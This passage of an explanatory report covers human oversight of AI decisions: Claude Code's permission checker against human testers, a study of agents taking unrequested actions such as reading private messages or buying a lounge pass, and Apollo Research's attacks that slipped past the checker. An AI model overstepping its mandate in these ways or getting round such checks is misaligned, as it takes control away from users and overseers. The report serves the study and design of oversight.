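The largest of these experiments compared people with the permission checker in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

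The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports where the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or about 5%. Requiring a person's approval as well as the checker's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been independent of the checker's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the checker missed were therefore probably harder for people to recognise too.

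Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so that rate alone proves little. People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they may pay more attention when they make one decision about a whole task instead of dozens about single steps.

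Claude Code returns to manual approval after the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users may then have to start reviewing actions late in a long session, when the testers did worst, although the blocks might also make users more alert.

Anthropic tested its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A developer protecting a real database might be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) similarly reports that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own work.

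The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of the checker's known mistakes involve ordinary commands that go beyond what the user wanted. Users often know which files are theirs when the checker doesn't, so they might judge these cases better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the experiment, agrees that the checker is better than constant approval requests. But he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which leaves less for a person or a checker to catch.

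### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also set rules before the agent starts, when they aren't tired or in the middle of a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

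One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user. The third group chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
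|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 18 | 40% |
| A model first, then the user | 54% | 10 | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 67% |

The participants who chose their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions themselves during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people had approved 133. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking any useful ones, but only ten of 35 participants chose it.

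The second group's result matters for any system that defers cases to people. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions to participants, who still approved 46% of them. The prompt described the action in plain language but gave no reason for the escalation.

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. The agent asked 31 people in the rules group about phoning the airport, and all of them said yes. Many users would welcome the call. The study involved no real money or data, and its four categories were broad. Only the 20-point difference between users' own rules and approving every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

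An organisation that chooses "ask" defers the decision to a later review, so people get only as much protection as that review provides. If an action should never happen, the organisation should forbid it in advance.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A reviewer who receives a doubtful case usually sees the model's verdict along with it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of seeing a model's answer on 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance, either alone or with suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

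Caseworkers scored 49% on their own and about 76% with help from the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time. If the caseworkers had copied the chatbots' answers, they would have scored about 20 points higher still.

On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong chatbot suggestion, caseworkers answered 38% correctly on their own, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 points. On the easy questions, which they usually got right on their own, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about two thirds, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Caseworkers also couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's actual accuracy and the accuracy they perceived was 0.04.

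The researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools, which kept them from checking suggestions as they might at work. These caseworkers also cover many programmes, whereas a government eligibility worker knows one or two in depth. The result is a reason for caution about showing people answers they cannot check.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers such a means in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. They studied debt collection cases in Los Angeles, where the court checks over a dozen requirements. Case files average 55 pages, and the court's staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. For the experiment, the researchers grouped the requirements into seven, such as proof of who owns the debt and a last payment recent enough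 for the creditor to sue. This is a conjunctive test because a case must meet every requirement.

The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, judged each part of each requirement separately. It showed quotes or tables from the file next to its recommendation, after a program had located them in the original documents. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of them with the assistant and half without.

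| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
| All seven right, if errors were independent | 42% | 63% |
| Cases that should have failed outright, caught | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Cases claiming too much money, caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

(The second row applies the product formula to the published accuracy for each requirement.)

Students with the assistant were also 26% faster. They gained most on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, probably because checking a quote is quicker than finding it. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but followed some. Since the experiment only compared students with and without the assistant, it can't separate the effect of the quotes from that of the recommendations.

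The students without the assistant also did much better than the court. Among the cases sampled because a creditor had requested judgment, six had major defects, but the court had refused none of the requests. The students had ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, so time and a list of conditions may matter more than the assistant.

Changing how a model's output is displayed can make people rely less on its answer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the German legal provision that each post violated. One group saw a single suggested provision with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help.

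| AI assistance | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% right | 82% right |
| Wrong | 46% right | 74% right |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they were close to the right answer. The five-point difference with correct assistance could be due to chance, but if it is real, the arguments raise overall accuracy only when the model is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Using them also took about half a minute longer. An office could therefore show the arguments only for doubtful conditions, where the model is most often wrong.

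In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more common, but it seemed to make its effects worse.

Careful human reviewers make mistakes too. In the invented court cases in *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision, while the human judges sometimes did not. The facts and correct outcomes were unusually clear in those cases, so the results show only that people also misapply rules.

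### What the law requires

Some uses require a person whether or not the person improves accuracy. Four sets of rules cover most of the uses discussed here:

| Law | Uses covered | Human role | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects | Generally no such decisions, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws | since May 2018 |
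| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, including those that decide eligibility for public benefits | Trained people with authority to override or stop the system | from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Complaints about moderation on online platforms, except small ones | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't rest solely on automation | since February 2024 |
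| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on whether care is medically necessary | Only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may decide | since January 2025 |

Where Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because of a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Adding a token reviewer may not take a system outside Article 22. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a benefits officer who approves whatever the model returns probably adds little legal protection. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so organisations should check the current text.

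The AI Act's oversight rules require systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Content moderation as such is not on the list.

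The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, whether the platform removed their post or left up a post they reported. Platforms must also give reasons when they restrict a post and disclose whether they used automation.

California's law forbids an AI tool to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That protects patients when the model alone would wrongly fail them, but not when a doctor accepts the model's recommendation without reading the file.

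None of these laws has specific rules for permission checkers. They probably don't cover the decision on Marta's train ticket either, because refusing 140 euros is unlikely to count as a significant effect. If so, an expense office could choose its own form of review.

### A review procedure

The evidence for the steps below varies a good deal.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show each condition with its evidence | Controlled study of court files |
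| Have the reviewer judge a doubtful condition before seeing the verdict | Reasoned advice, with indirect evidence |
| Audit passed cases as well as refused ones | Statistics, and the defects found in Los Angeles |
| Give reasons and an appeal | Required by law in some uses, otherwise reasoned advice |
| Record the versions of the rule and the model | Reasoned advice |
| Rerun the test set after every change | Measured changes in models and checkers |

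For Marta's late approval, the reviewer should see the condition "a manager approved the expense beforehand", the ticket dated 3 March and the approval dated 5 March, with both dates highlighted in the original documents. The reviewer should also be able to open the whole file, because the model may have quoted the wrong approval or missed an earlier one.

The reviewer should then answer on screen whether the approval came before the purchase, and only afterwards see the model's verdict. If the two answers differ, a second person can decide. None of the experiments above tested this order. The reason for it is that wrong suggestions misled caseworkers on questions they could usually answer alone. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), whom Yan cites, also found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance, though their experiment did not involve compliance files.

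The software also needs a safe default for unanswered questions. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the software marked a requirement as satisfied if the student had not reached it after ten minutes. This was reasonable for scoring an experiment, but in a live system it would cause every unread condition to be skipped. An unanswered condition should stay open and hold up the payment.

Reviewers also need fewer cases and more time. The office could limit how many cases a person reviews in a row, since testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. No study cited here establishes the right limit, so the office should find it by planting known near-miss claims in the queue and comparing how many of them reviewers catch early and late in the day.

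A useful refusal states which condition the claim failed and the fact that made it fail: "Your manager approved this ticket on 5 March, two days after you bought it." Marta can answer that by forwarding her manager's approval email from 27 February, but she can do little with "your claim does not comply with the policy". Someone other than the original reviewer should decide her appeal, preferably before seeing the earlier verdict.

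*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that communities need deliberation and appeals to interpret their own values, because AI can only draw on the past. A successful moderation appeal may therefore show that a rule needs changing, even though the model applied it correctly.

### How many passed claims to audit

Appeals rarely reveal false passes, because someone who receives money by mistake has little reason to complain. The Los Angeles debt cases are an exception because a wrong pass harms the defendant, but only 6% of defendants in such cases respond at all. Worledge and colleagues found the errors by auditing 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them and awarded a smaller sum in another 10%.

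Suppose 2% of the claims that the expense office pays should have failed. The chance that a random sample of n paid claims includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^n

To make this chance at least 95%, the office needs 149 claims. But an auditor can miss an error too. If the auditor recognises a share c of the wrongly paid claims, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.02 × c)^n, and the sample has to grow:

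| Share of wrong payments the auditor recognises | Claims to sample |
|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 80% | 186 |
| 50% | 299 |
| 13.6% (as in Anthropic's experiment) | 1,100 |

With a perfect auditor, finding no errors in 149 claims gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. If the plan allows one error, the sample has to be 236 claims. The same sample sizes apply to wrong refusals, which need a separate sample of refused claims.

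The error rate among paid claims can be low even when a model skips conditions. For the skipping model in the earlier example, it would be only 2.7%.

The office can measure c by planting near-miss claims among the audited ones. It should mix paid, refused and planted claims in one batch and hide the verdicts so that the auditor doesn't know what answer to expect. A second person should check every error the auditor reports. In Los Angeles, pairs of trained annotators disagreed about a single requirement in up to 12% of cases, so the researchers used the majority answer from three annotators.

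Paid claims whose approval and purchase dates are close together deserve more attention than others. If these were 10% of paid claims but included 80% of the wrong payments, 16% of them would be wrong, and a sample of 18 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment. The office should still keep a random sample of all paid claims in case the errors are elsewhere.

At 5 euros per review, auditing 149 claims costs 745 euros. If the office pays 10,000 claims a year and 2% are wrong at 140 euros each, the errors cost 28,000 euros a year. Longer files cost much more to audit. The annotators in Los Angeles spent about 14 minutes per case, so reading 149 cases once would take about 35 hours.

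### Records and retesting

When an audit finds an error, the office has to know which other claims might have the same error. For every claim, it should record the text of the rule, the prompt, the model and its version, the answer and evidence for each condition, the reviewer's answer before and after seeing the model's verdict, and the final decision. For example, if someone edited the prompt on 1 June and dropped the word "beforehand", the office can find every claim paid under that prompt and check the approval dates.

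Reviewers should run the full test set, including the near-miss cases, altered rules and reworded questions, after any change to the rule, prompt or model. They should also run it on a regular schedule, since a model can change while its name stays the same.

The office should compare the results case by case, because the total can improve even when there are new errors. Anthropic strengthened its checker after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. On a second set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new misses could matter more than the average if they all involved the same condition.

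Apollo hid the second set from Anthropic so that Anthropic could not adjust the checker to fit it. An expense office can do the same by having one person hide some test claims from whoever edits the prompt, and by replacing those claims once the editor has seen them.
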